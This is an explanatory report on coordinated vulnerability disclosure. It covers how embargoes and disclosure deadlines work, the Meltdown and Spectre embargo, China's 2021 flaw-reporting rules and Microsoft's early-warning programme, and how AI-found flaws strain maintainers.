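# AI-found software vulnerabilities and disclosure embargoes: who is told first, and whether maintainers can keep up

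## How coordinated disclosure and embargoes work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Announcing it immediately warns users but also alerts attackers before a fix exists, while keeping quiet leaves the flaw in place for someone less scrupulous to find. Most of the industry therefore uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can repair the flaw, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy is called an embargo, and the people and organisations who know of the flaw before the public make up the embargo circle. Small vendors, volunteer programmers and foreign governments are often outside it. AI systems that find flaws faster than people can repair them are now straining this system.

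The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes vulnerability reports between finders and the affected parties. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to two questions that every participant keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when participants have nothing left to do and nobody else needs to be told anything.

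### One flaw, from discovery to repair

An open-source library that turns image files into thumbnails might have two maintainers, volunteers who look after it in their spare time. Their project is "upstream", and everyone who ships or runs the code is "downstream". Here that means the Linux distributions (packaged versions of the Linux operating system) that include the library, a phone maker that builds it into a photo app, a hosting company whose customers upload pictures, and a hospital that runs one of the distributions on its servers.

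A researcher finds a memory-safety error in an open-source library. She is the finder and usually also the reporter, though CERT/CC distinguishes the two roles because one person may discover a flaw and another report it. She writes to the private address in the project's security policy. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, advises maintainers in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* to acknowledge the report within a day or two, before they know whether it is valid. If nobody answers, the flaw affects many manufacturers, or the finder and maintainer have a dispute, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which looks for the right contacts and relays messages between the parties.

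The next step is triage, which means checking whether the report is real, how serious it is and whether the project already knows about it. OpenSSF sorts reports into four categories: software working as intended, feature requests, ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities. Only vulnerabilities go forward, meaning flaws that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. Suggestions for making the code sturdier do not count as vulnerabilities.

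The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker could reach the flaw (over the internet, or only with physical access to the machine), what privileges or help from a user the attack needs, and how much damage it does. A score of 9 or more counts as critical, and one from 7 to 8.9 as high. If a stranger can trigger the thumbnail flaw by uploading a picture, it will score near the top. The score measures how bad an attack would be and doesn't predict whether anyone will attempt one.

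The volunteers confirm the flaw and agree on an embargo period with the researcher. They write the fix in private, because an attacker could learn of the flaw from a fix tested in public. But fewer people then review the change, and a hurried fix may leave part of the flaw in place or break something else. When OpenSSF wrote its advice, GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, did not run automated tests on the private copies used for such fixes.

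Meanwhile the maintainers request a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue with one numbered record per known flaw. Several hundred organisations, most of them software companies, can assign numbers for the products they cover. MITRE, the American non-profit that administers the catalogue, assigns numbers for open-source projects that no other organisation covers. The number matters because many system administrators follow the catalogue and would never see an announcement from a two-person project.

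Before a vulnerability is published, the software's maintainers may notify some downstream parties. Operating system distributions get this notice through a private mailing list run by Openwall, a security project, which sets out the rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Embargoes on the list may last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Members may use what they learn only to prepare a fix for their own users. They may not tell customers or colleagues elsewhere in the same company, or release an unexplained update before the embargo ends. A member who leaks information must immediately tell the reporter and the list, then investigate. To join, a distribution needs users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw's publication. It should also be more than a rebuild of another system,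 and an established participant must vouch for it.

On the agreed day, the volunteers release the new version, publish an advisory and have the CVE record filled in. OpenSSF recommends a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, so administrators have working days ahead of them. It sees little use in withholding technical details for long, since attackers can compare the old code with the new.

The hospital is still vulnerable until its distribution ships the update and someone on the staff installs it. The phone maker must notice the release, build the new library into its app, test it and send it to millions of handsets. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, used the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when a fix exists but the companies that supply the end user have not yet adopted it.

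### Why finders set deadlines

Nothing in this sequence obliges the maintainers to hurry, and for a long time finders could only wait. Project Zero (2019) recounts that Google's researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date of publication. Many fixes took over six months, and some reports never led to a fix. These delays can harm users because attackers find or buy many of the same flaws, so a quiet embargo may protect only the vendor. Finders responded by setting deadlines. After a set number of days, the finder publishes whether or not a fix is ready.

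Project Zero chose a 90-day deadline, and Google (2015) extended it to the rest of the company, noting that Yahoo also allowed 90 days and that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120. Vendors disliked these deadlines. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* describes how, in January 2015, Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft's fix was due, and did the same to Apple less than two weeks later. The following month, Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix about to ship. In 2021 it added 30 days after any fix released on time, so that users could install the fix before the details came out. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw that the vendor fixed on day 47 became public on day 77.

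The record suggests that deadlines work, at least for finders like Project Zero. By July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. One vendor answered reports 40 per cent faster than before. Ten cases had received a longer deadline, the longest being 216 days for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Some of the speed came from delaying other people's reports, as Project Zero concedes that certain vendors moved its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

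AI has weakened Project Zero's answer to the objection that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Project Zero had replied that this happened rarely, and that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone able to do it could have found another way in. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) described it as a reasonable, if imperfect, assumption that attackers need no time to turn a published fix into an attack. The extra 30 days for installing fixes therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy, and Project Zero dropped them. It now publishes 90 days after the report in almost every case, and will cut that to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Severity does not affect the timing because, Silvanovich argues, it changes how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it.

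Vendors raised three worries when Project Zero consulted them. An abrupt change could expose unrepaired flaws to attackers while companies were still reorganising. Companies might repair less serious flaws first because those had tighter deadlines. And a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero adopted a gradual schedule in response. Other finders have also moved toward shorter deadlines, including Anthropic, which will allow 30 or 45 days from January 2027, but deadlines have never been uniform. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, while OpenAI decided in June 2025 to leave its timelines open-ended by default. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects AI to find more complex flaws that take longer to repair.

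Short deadlines take the most time away from the later steps. OpenSSF allows up to 30 working days for early notice to downstream providers alone, which is longer than the full 30 calendar days that Project Zero will grant in 2028.

### Who belongs in the circle

During the embargo, the only people who know about the thumbnail library's vulnerability are the researcher, the two volunteer maintainers, perhaps a coordinator and, in the last week, the distributions' security staff. The phone maker, the hosting company and the hospital are not told. Should the volunteers have told them too?

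CERT/CC warns that a leak grows more likely with every added party and every added day. Suppose each member of an embargo independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret before the embargo ends. The chance of at least one leak among *n* members is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 10 per cent for ten members, about 39 per cent for fifty and 87 per cent for two hundred. These figures are only illustrative, because real members differ and one careless firm may be a greater danger than fifty careful ones. A leak can also happen without malice, through a revealing change to public code or a hint to a customer.

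Embargoes also put the people left out of them at a disadvantage. By the day of publication, insiders have already prepared, while a hosting company outside the embargo learns of the flaw when attackers do. The insiders' head start, meaning how much earlier they learn of a flaw than an exposed outsider does, mattered less when attackers needed days or weeks to build on an announcement. If attackers need almost no time, the outsider has no safe period in which to catch up.

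Both dangers were present in October 2026, when maintainers fixed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. Researchers working with an OpenAI model had found one of them that August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition that prepared for two months, with Cloudflare and other providers readying protections before the announcement. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies meant to release the patches and the news together, but the process broke down at the last moment. Many site owners took their sites offline while they waited for the patches.

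Organisations that handle flaws differ on who should be told about them early. Project Zero by default shares its reports only with the party responsible for the fix, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent criteria for inclusion. After the PHP affair, OpenAI proposed telling more organisations. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI would weigh an organisation's protective role, the time it needs to act and its ability to handle sensitive information, apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, and leave the final decision to the maintainers. OpenAI asked for outside help on questions including how to balance wide notice against the risk of a leak. Under a simpler policy that Willis tried in 2025, Project Zero began to announce publicly, within about a week of a report, which vendor had received it, for which product, and when the deadline would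 expire, with no technical details. A phone maker that had not received the report would at least know to expect a fix or disclosure.

These rules reflect two standards of fairness. Under the first, the finder owes early notice to those who can fix the flaw. The distributors' list follows this standard, which keeps the circle small and useful. But it favours established groups, because "can fix" tends to mean "has a record of fixing and knows someone who will vouch for it". Under the second, the finder owes early notice to those who would be harmed by learning late. A hospital cannot rewrite a flawed image library, for example, but with a day's warning it could switch off image uploads. For a widely used library, though, this standard covers nearly everyone, and telling them all would end the secrecy that protects them.

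The two standards often give the same result. The phone maker meets both, since it must rebuild its own app and its customers are at risk, and it is excluded only because the list is limited to operating-system distributors. The standards differ on the hospital. OpenSSF defends early notice to large service providers as protection for the people who depend on them, and denies that it is a privilege for prominent customers. That is a fair defence, but oddly, a hospital that rents its servers from a provider on the list is safer on publication day than one that runs its own.

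All these arrangements depend on reports arriving slowly enough for someone to read them. AI systems now produce thousands of candidate findings, which are suspected flaws that nobody has yet checked, and people still do most of the checking and fixing. Silvanovich's team finds several flaws a week in products that used to yield a few a year. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, divides the work into scanning, triage, fixing and installation. It says many projects are stuck at triage, where one report can take hours or days, and Kubernetes has begun to stall at fixing as well. Some finders do part of the checking themselves. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every report from an automated system before it goes out. Valsorda (2026), drawing on experience as the former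 head of security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that embargoes now matter much less. Reports used to earn special treatment because they offered rare insight and confidentiality, but anyone can now ask a model for the same insight. Valsorda adds that attackers probably have the same trouble telling real flaws from false ones.

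## Meltdown and Spectre: a long embargo among large companies

Meltdown and Spectre, which Project Zero and several other groups published on 3 January 2018, are flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and working ahead. This leaves traces that an attacker's program can use to work out data it isn't allowed to read, such as passwords or encryption keys. Companies that rent out computing power faced the greatest risk, because they run many customers' programs on one machine. Google (2018) reported that an attacker on one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) could read the memory of another on the same hardware.

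After the 216-day embargo ended, Congress made the companies explain who knew what and when. Their answers give a rough measure of each group's head start.

### How the circle grew

Jann Horn, the Project Zero researcher who found the flaws, reported Spectre on 1 June 2017 to Intel and AMD, which sell processors, and to Arm, which designs them for other companies to make. The first report did not cover Meltdown, which the team thought unlikely to work until it ran further tests (Horn, 2018). Ten other researchers also reported the flaws before they were made public.

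Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said that Project Zero had moved it to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies developing fixes. But the chipmakers chose who else to tell, Matt Linton of Google's incident response team said on a conference panel (SearchSecurity, *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, 2018).

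Arm began telling its partners about the flaws within ten days. According to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018), by the company's chief marketing officer, Arm first told its "architecture partners", which build their own processors to Arm's specification and so had to check those designs themselves. "Implementation partners", which manufacture Arm's finished designs, had no fixes of their own to write and heard in January 2018.

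Google's incident response team learned of the flaws in mid-July, 45 days after the report, because the chipmakers had wrongly assumed that Horn had already told the right colleagues. Work on protecting web browsers began only in late October, after Microsoft showed the others that browsers could be attacked too. Until then most messages had passed through the chipmakers, which seldom talk to one another. In early November the chipmakers, the researchers and a few software companies finally met in person. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, officially learned of the flaws at the end of that month. Intel told some computer makers and cloud companies once the fixes were ready to test.

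By then the secret was getting out. Linux developers do much of their work on public mailing lists, so outsiders could see large, hurried changes under way. The Register, a British technology site, ran its story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days ahead of schedule. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* attributes the early publication to experts who worked out that operating-system developers were preparing patches for a serious processor flaw. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that a tweet drew more attention to it. On the evening of 3 January, Machek (2018), in *KAISER, fun with the CPUs*, guessed that half the readers of the Linux kernel's mailing list already knew.

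### Who learned late

Joyent, a cloud company owned by Samsung, was among the companies that got no warning. "Other folks had a six-month head start," its chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report that Fox Business ran as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, complained of Intel's "strict embargo", according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*.

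The same article reports that FreeBSD, one of the BSD family of free operating systems that run many servers and network devices, could not estimate when its patches would be ready. One possible reason for limiting notice to such projects comes from *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018). Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the Senate that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor whose own disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo, and that this may have happened with Meltdown and Spectre. His example was KRACK, a set of Wi-Fi flaws published in October 2017. OpenBSD, a sister project of FreeBSD, had released its KRACK fix weeks before the others.

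CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the announcement on 3 January. So did US-CERT, the emergency response team of the Department of Homeland Security, according to Intel. The White House's top cybersecurity official said that the National Security Agency had not known either. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but the leak came first. Senator John Thune, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). MeriTalk reports that Arm also gave early notice, but Kim's written testimony shows that this notice concerned a later flaw.

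The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Intel had told two Chinese customers, Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Lenovo in effect confirmed this, saying it had worked with processor and operating-system partners ahead of 3 January and that a non-disclosure agreement protected Intel's information. The claim about Alibaba rests on one unnamed person, and the company would not say when it learned. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that Thune later said the committee had confirmed that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, also knew early. So at least two Chinese companies knew before US-CERT did. They probably had much less advance notice than Intel's own seven months, since Intel says it told customers only after the main work on the fixes.

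Claims that the Chinese government knew rest on inference. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who runs a security company, called it a "near certainty" because the authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba said the idea that it had passed anything on was baseless, and researchers found no sign of misuse. Intel seems to have chosen these companies because they could test and install fixes, regardless of nationality. Project Glasswing, a 2026 Anthropic programme, later drew the reverse complaint from parties outside the United States.

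| Who | When they learned | Days before 3 January 2018 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 | Horn |
| Arm's architecture partners | by 11 June | at least 206 | Kim |
| Google's incident response team | mid-July | about 171 | SearchSecurity |
| Red Hat | end of November | about 35 | SearchSecurity |
| Lenovo and Huawei | before publication, date unclear | unknown | Fox Business, MeriTalk |
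| Arm's implementation partners | January 2018 | 2 at most | Kim |
| Joyent and other smaller cloud companies | on publication | 0 | Fox Business |
| US-CERT and CERT/CC | 3 January | 0 | Intel |

### The companies' case for a small circle

On 24 January 2018 four Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. They asked how the companies had set up the embargo and why it had excluded sectors such as health care, manufacturing and energy, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). Three weeks later the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) wrote to twelve organisations with its own questions, including which US or foreign agencies each company had contacted.

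All seven companies that answered the House defended the embargo as standard practice. Intel argued that early notice helps only people who can act on it. Because Intel mostly sells components, it cannot update a hospital's computers itself, so it worked first with those who could write fixes, and then with the computer makers and cloud companies that would test and deliver them. It said that telling hospitals or power companies would have raised the risk of a leak without making the fixes arrive sooner. Intel also judged the danger to industrial control systems to be low, because an attacker must first run a program on the target machine and most such systems do not run outside software.

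Secrecy mattered more than usual because the flaws were hard to repair. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure* compares the case with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library. Heartbleed was easy to exploit, but updating the library fixed it. Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in the chips, so permanently removing most of the danger requires new processors. Until people replace their machines, they depend on changes to operating systems and to microcode, the low-level instructions that a chipmaker can update. An attacker who learned of the flaws in July 2017 would have had months to exploit them on undefended machines.

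Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced soon after the leak that they had largely protected their cloud customers. Manion, whose organisation the companies had not told about the flaws during the embargo, still told the Senate that the process was "reasonably successful", because rival firms had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. Thousands of people worked on the problem, and Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, was shocked that it had stayed secret for so long.

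The argument for leaving governments out is a little different. A government can be a customer and a regulator as well as a defender, and a vendor that tells one must decide whether to tell the others. Manion reported that vendors gave this as a reason for telling none, and accepted that the difficulty was real. A company with customers in both the United States and China is at least consistent if it tells neither government.

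### What the delay cost

In its reply, Intel relied on there being no sign that attackers had used the flaws. This is weak evidence, since Kim told the Senate that Arm has no way to detect whether anyone has exploited them. Ten researchers outside Project Zero also reported the flaws before publication, so the longer the embargo lasted, the less safely the companies could assume that no attackers knew about them.

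Intel also argued that telling more technology companies would probably not have sped up the fixes. The conference panelists gave a different account. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat had to press hard to bring in other commercial Linux companies, which then helped to write the fixes. The browser work started nearly five months into the embargo. Doerr said that collaboration improved by an order of magnitude after the November meeting, and Linton recalled that "we were all afraid to talk to one another" until then. Companies spent much of the embargo finding out who else was working on the problem. CERT/CC routinely connects affected parties, and a coordinator might have saved some of those months.

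Smaller cloud companies have the strongest complaint. They met Intel's own test, because they could install fixes that their customers could not, and Manion singled out users of shared cloud machines as particularly at risk. Intel told some cloud providers, including Amazon but not Joyent, and the difference between those two was size. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January, 16 days after publication, and Rackspace had several teams working on one later that month. During those weeks the details were public, and larger competitors could advertise that they were safe. The disadvantage is clear from the dates alone, though the complaints come from interested parties, who describe losing time and customers' patience but mention no attack.

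The surprise disclosure also left those who advise the public unprepared. US-CERT first linked to guidance that only a new chip could fully remove the flaws, and later told people to install patches. The first advice was nearly right about the hardware but useless to anyone who had to protect a working system that week. Manion thought Meltdown and Spectre had drawn more attention than the risk deserved, and that the scramble to understand them took defenders away from more urgent problems.

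The patches caused trouble. Some Intel microcode made computers unstable, a Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting, and an early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion attributed these problems to the complexity of the work and, in some cases, to a lack of time. More notice would have given outsiders a chance to test the patches, though it would not have prevented every problem, since Intel and Microsoft had months to prepare. Thune and Greg Walden, the chairman of the House committee, likewise warned of added risk for companies that must test patches at length before using them, in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

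The companies kept quiet mainly because they feared a leak, but Manion's figures suggest that they overestimated the danger. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in private, and of none by US-CERT or its sister agencies. That is well under one case in a thousand. The rate understates the risk in this case, because it omits leaks that nobody traced and few of the other cases were as tempting to leak. Still, CERT/CC routinely tells a wider group than the chipmakers did. The leak that ended this embargo came from the repair work, which the companies could not have hidden however few outsiders they told.

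### From the hearing to the guidance

The Senate committee held its hearing on 11 July 2018, a day after researchers revealed two more variants of Spectre. Intel declined to testify, so Kim was the only industry witness. Senator Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". According to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018), Kim said the flaws were unprecedented in their complexity, and Manion called the delay "probably too long".

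Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report flaws promptly to Homeland Security. Thune preferred that the industry change without a law. Wiley Connect's *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk* (2018), a law firm's summary, called disclosure legislation "far from imminent".

Some companies had already begun giving earlier notice. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm briefed Homeland Security before publication and gave the affected implementation partners about a month's notice, compared with at most two days for the first variants. Thune said several companies had told the government of the newer variants more than a month ahead.

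The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international body, issued guidelines on disclosure among many parties in June 2017, the month Horn reported the flaws to the chipmakers. Intel's reply to Congress cites FIRST only for the CVSS severity scores. Manion, who helped lead the FIRST group behind the guidelines, called disclosure between one finder and one vendor "largely a solved problem" and disclosure among many vendors unsolved. But he thought the chipmakers could have told the government sooner without new rules, because existing advice already allowed for it.

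Manion also testified that in such a case notice should go first to the companies that made the flawed component and can repair it, here Intel, AMD and Arm. It should then go to those that build on the component, such as Microsoft, Apple and other makers of operating systems, and, in rare cases, after that to large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and the teams that advise them. This order combines the two standards of fairness by first telling those who can fix a flaw and then those it would harm. A wider circle means a shorter embargo, but waiting until the last few days to widen it is risky. Microsoft has a programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice of a disclosure. On the planned schedule that notice would have gone out on 4 January, a day after the flaws became public.

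Tyzenhaus (2018) of CERT/CC argued in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, slides for FIRST, that the usual "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which one party writes separately to every vendor, breaks down as the number of vendors grows. Tyzenhaus proposed a private shared workspace where vendors could see one another. The coordinator would set the dates and invite vendors, and newcomers could read the whole discussion so far. Microsoft had similarly told Congress that complicated cases call for conference calls and common mailing lists. Under such a system, Google's response team would probably not have lost 45 days to a false assumption.

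Nobody settled which governments should be told about a vulnerability during an embargo. Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case, and suggested a more formal network of national teams that agree to keep embargoes. CERT/CC already shared some reports with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. Manion conceded that vendors might be reluctant to work with a government-run network. Another option was an independent charity or company.

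## State reporting duties and Microsoft's early-warning programme

In 2018 nobody could show that Lenovo or Huawei had told the Chinese government about Meltdown and Spectre. There has been less need to guess since 1 September 2021, when Chinese rules began requiring companies that supply hardware or software in the country to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. Such a duty gives a government access to embargoed information whether or not the finder and the vendor want it to have that access. If the chipmakers had been under the same duty in June 2017, the ministry would have known about Spectre 214 days before the public did.

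### China's rules of 2021

MIIT issued the rules in July 2021 together with the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security. Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a client summary from the law firm Han Kun, sorts the duties by whom they bind. The heaviest fall on suppliers of "network products", which include hardware and software. A supplier must keep a channel open for reports of flaws, keep logs of them for at least six months, and check and repair any flaw it learns of. If the flaw is in a component that another company made, the supplier must tell that company. It must also tell its own customers, including manufacturers who build on the product, how to protect themselves. Within two days it must report the flaw to MIIT's platform for sharing threat information. A supplier that refuses to comply, or whose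 failure has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

Companies must report a flaw within two days but need only repair it in a timely way, so the ministry will usually know of a flaw before a fix exists. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, called the two-day report "the most troubling part of the law" in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rules are also vague about when the two days begin. A company that scans its own code with an AI model may have hundreds of possible flaws within a day, and the rules do not make clear whether it must report them on suspicion or only after triage.

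Researchers may not publish a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it. A researcher who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess the matter jointly with the supplier and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which then handle publication. Researchers may not release tools for exploiting a flaw or exaggerate its danger, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish anything about flaws. Under these rules, a Chinese researcher whose report goes unanswered cannot publish after 90 days, as Project Zero does.

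Another clause forbids researchers from giving undisclosed information about a flaw to any organisation or person abroad except the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher who found the flaw in the thumbnail library could therefore write to its two volunteers, but apparently not to CERT/CC if they didn't answer. It is less clear whether the researcher could tell the Linux distributions, which ship the library and might count as suppliers themselves. The clause allows a finder to report a flaw to a single vendor, but it obstructs the coordination among many vendors that Meltdown and Spectre needed.

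The rules may also give the ministry reports of flaws in foreign companies' products. Western "bug bounty" platforms pay researchers for flaws and pass the reports to vendors. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told The Record that if such a platform complied with the two-day rule to keep its Chinese researchers, the ministry would learn of flaws in products that have nothing to do with China.

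### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. On 24 November 2021 the security team of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company Alibaba's cloud computing arm, privately told Apache that an attacker could use Log4j to run commands on machines that contained it. The flaw received the highest possible CVSS score, 10, and a very wide range of commercial products included Log4j. Apache released a fix on 10 December. The ministry's platform had received a report only on 9 December, from an organisation other than Alibaba Cloud.

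Alibaba Cloud had followed the usual practice of telling the upstream project first. Later in December the ministry suspended it for six months from a partnership for sharing security information. According to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), a think-tank study of Chinese security research, the apparent reason was that the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry directly and promptly. Alibaba Cloud afterwards said it had not at first understood how serious the flaw was.

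It isn't clear that Alibaba Cloud broke the 2021 rules. Duan and Xie read the two-day reporting duty as binding suppliers only for their own products, with everyone else merely encouraged to report, and Log4j was Apache's product. But Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, extends the duty to network operators, and *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) extends it to flaws in products that a company uses. Alibaba Cloud would have been liable under either reading. The Atlantic Council leaves open whether the ministry relied on the rules or on a clause in its contract with the company. The penalty, suspension from a partnership, fits the contract better, since Duan and Xie list warnings and fines for suppliers but no such suspension.

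For other Chinese companies, the legal basis probably matters less than the outcome. Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw only to the people who could fix it, and lost its standing with the ministry for half a year. After that, it was prudent for companies to tell the ministry as well. Had Alibaba Cloud done so, the ministry would have known about the flaw two weeks before the public, including Log4j users outside China.

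### Where the reports go

Cary and Del Rosso traced what happens after a company reports a flaw. MIIT's platform publishes nothing and passes reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response team, which has no connection with CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon. CNCERT/CC shares the flaws with partner organisations that are meant to build the information into defensive products. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the theft of data from the American insurer Anthem. In a 2024 interview with the public radio programme The World, Cary compared this to every US company having to report its flaws to the government's cyber defence agency, with the CIA and NSA then becoming partners in the database.

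The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database, which was collecting flaws long before 2021. Companies that join as its top-tier partners must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Lower tiers have smaller quotas. Cary and Del Rosso add up the quotas of all 151 partners to get a minimum of 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, though outsiders don't know how many flaws the partners actually submit. They consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks. Some earlier evidence supports this judgement. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database had published some serious flaws late, apparently so that state hackers could use them first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022)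 that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

The evidence that the 2021 rules in particular contribute to attacks is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and thought the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso point to CNCERT/CC's public database of flaws in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants. It published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. They infer that MIIT was not passing reports on to manufacturers, because manufacturers would have released fixes and the flaws would then have appeared in the database. Consistent with this, one foreign firm said it was filing its own flaws with the ministry but getting no reports back, and was hearing much less from Chinese researchers. However, the drop could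 also have happened because researchers stopped looking for flaws or stopped reporting them.

The Chinese system could help defenders if security companies can read the reports, because they could then learn to block an attack before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso grant that this would be a real advantage over the American system, where such companies mostly learn of a flaw when it gets a CVE record or when someone attacks their customers. They could not confirm that companies have this access. They also doubt that a government needs the reports for defence, because vendors took only nine days on average to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. That argument is weaker for difficult flaws, such as the PHP pair of 2026, on which defenders spent two months.

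A week after the PHP flaw was published, the US had fixed more than a quarter of its exposed services and China 4 per cent, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys cited in InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an essay by the journalist Chang Che. Che argues that China has become good at collecting flaws but poor at fixing them in bulk, which matters more now that AI is finding so many. One week of data on one flaw can't establish that, and patching speed depends on more than reporting law. But the figures suggest that a ministry can learn of a flaw early without that knowledge reaching the people who run the servers.

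### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Customers who are slow to install them depend on their antivirus and firewall products to block attacks. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives the makers of those products early details of the flaws. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically receive the details two weeks before the fixes, according to Shirohardware's *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025). Some also received proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of the flaw. Security firms can use it to check that their products recognise an attack, but it would also save an attacker most of the work of building one.

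The programme follows the second standard of fairness, because its members cannot repair Windows but can protect people a flaw would harm. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it in 2025. In 2012, Microsoft blamed a Chinese member for leaking details of a serious Windows flaw. TecnetOne's *Microsoft tightens security after SharePoint attacks linked to China* recounts that Microsoft also suspected another leak had preceded the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email servers.

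The third episode concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, of the Vietnamese company Viettel, won $100,000 for demonstrating a SharePoint flaw at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin that passes its findings to vendors. Chinese teams had dominated such contests for years until 2018, when their government stopped them from competing abroad, the Atlantic Council notes. Microsoft released its first fix on 8 July. Attacks had begun the day before, and the attackers went on to break into dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups it links to China, including two it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*.

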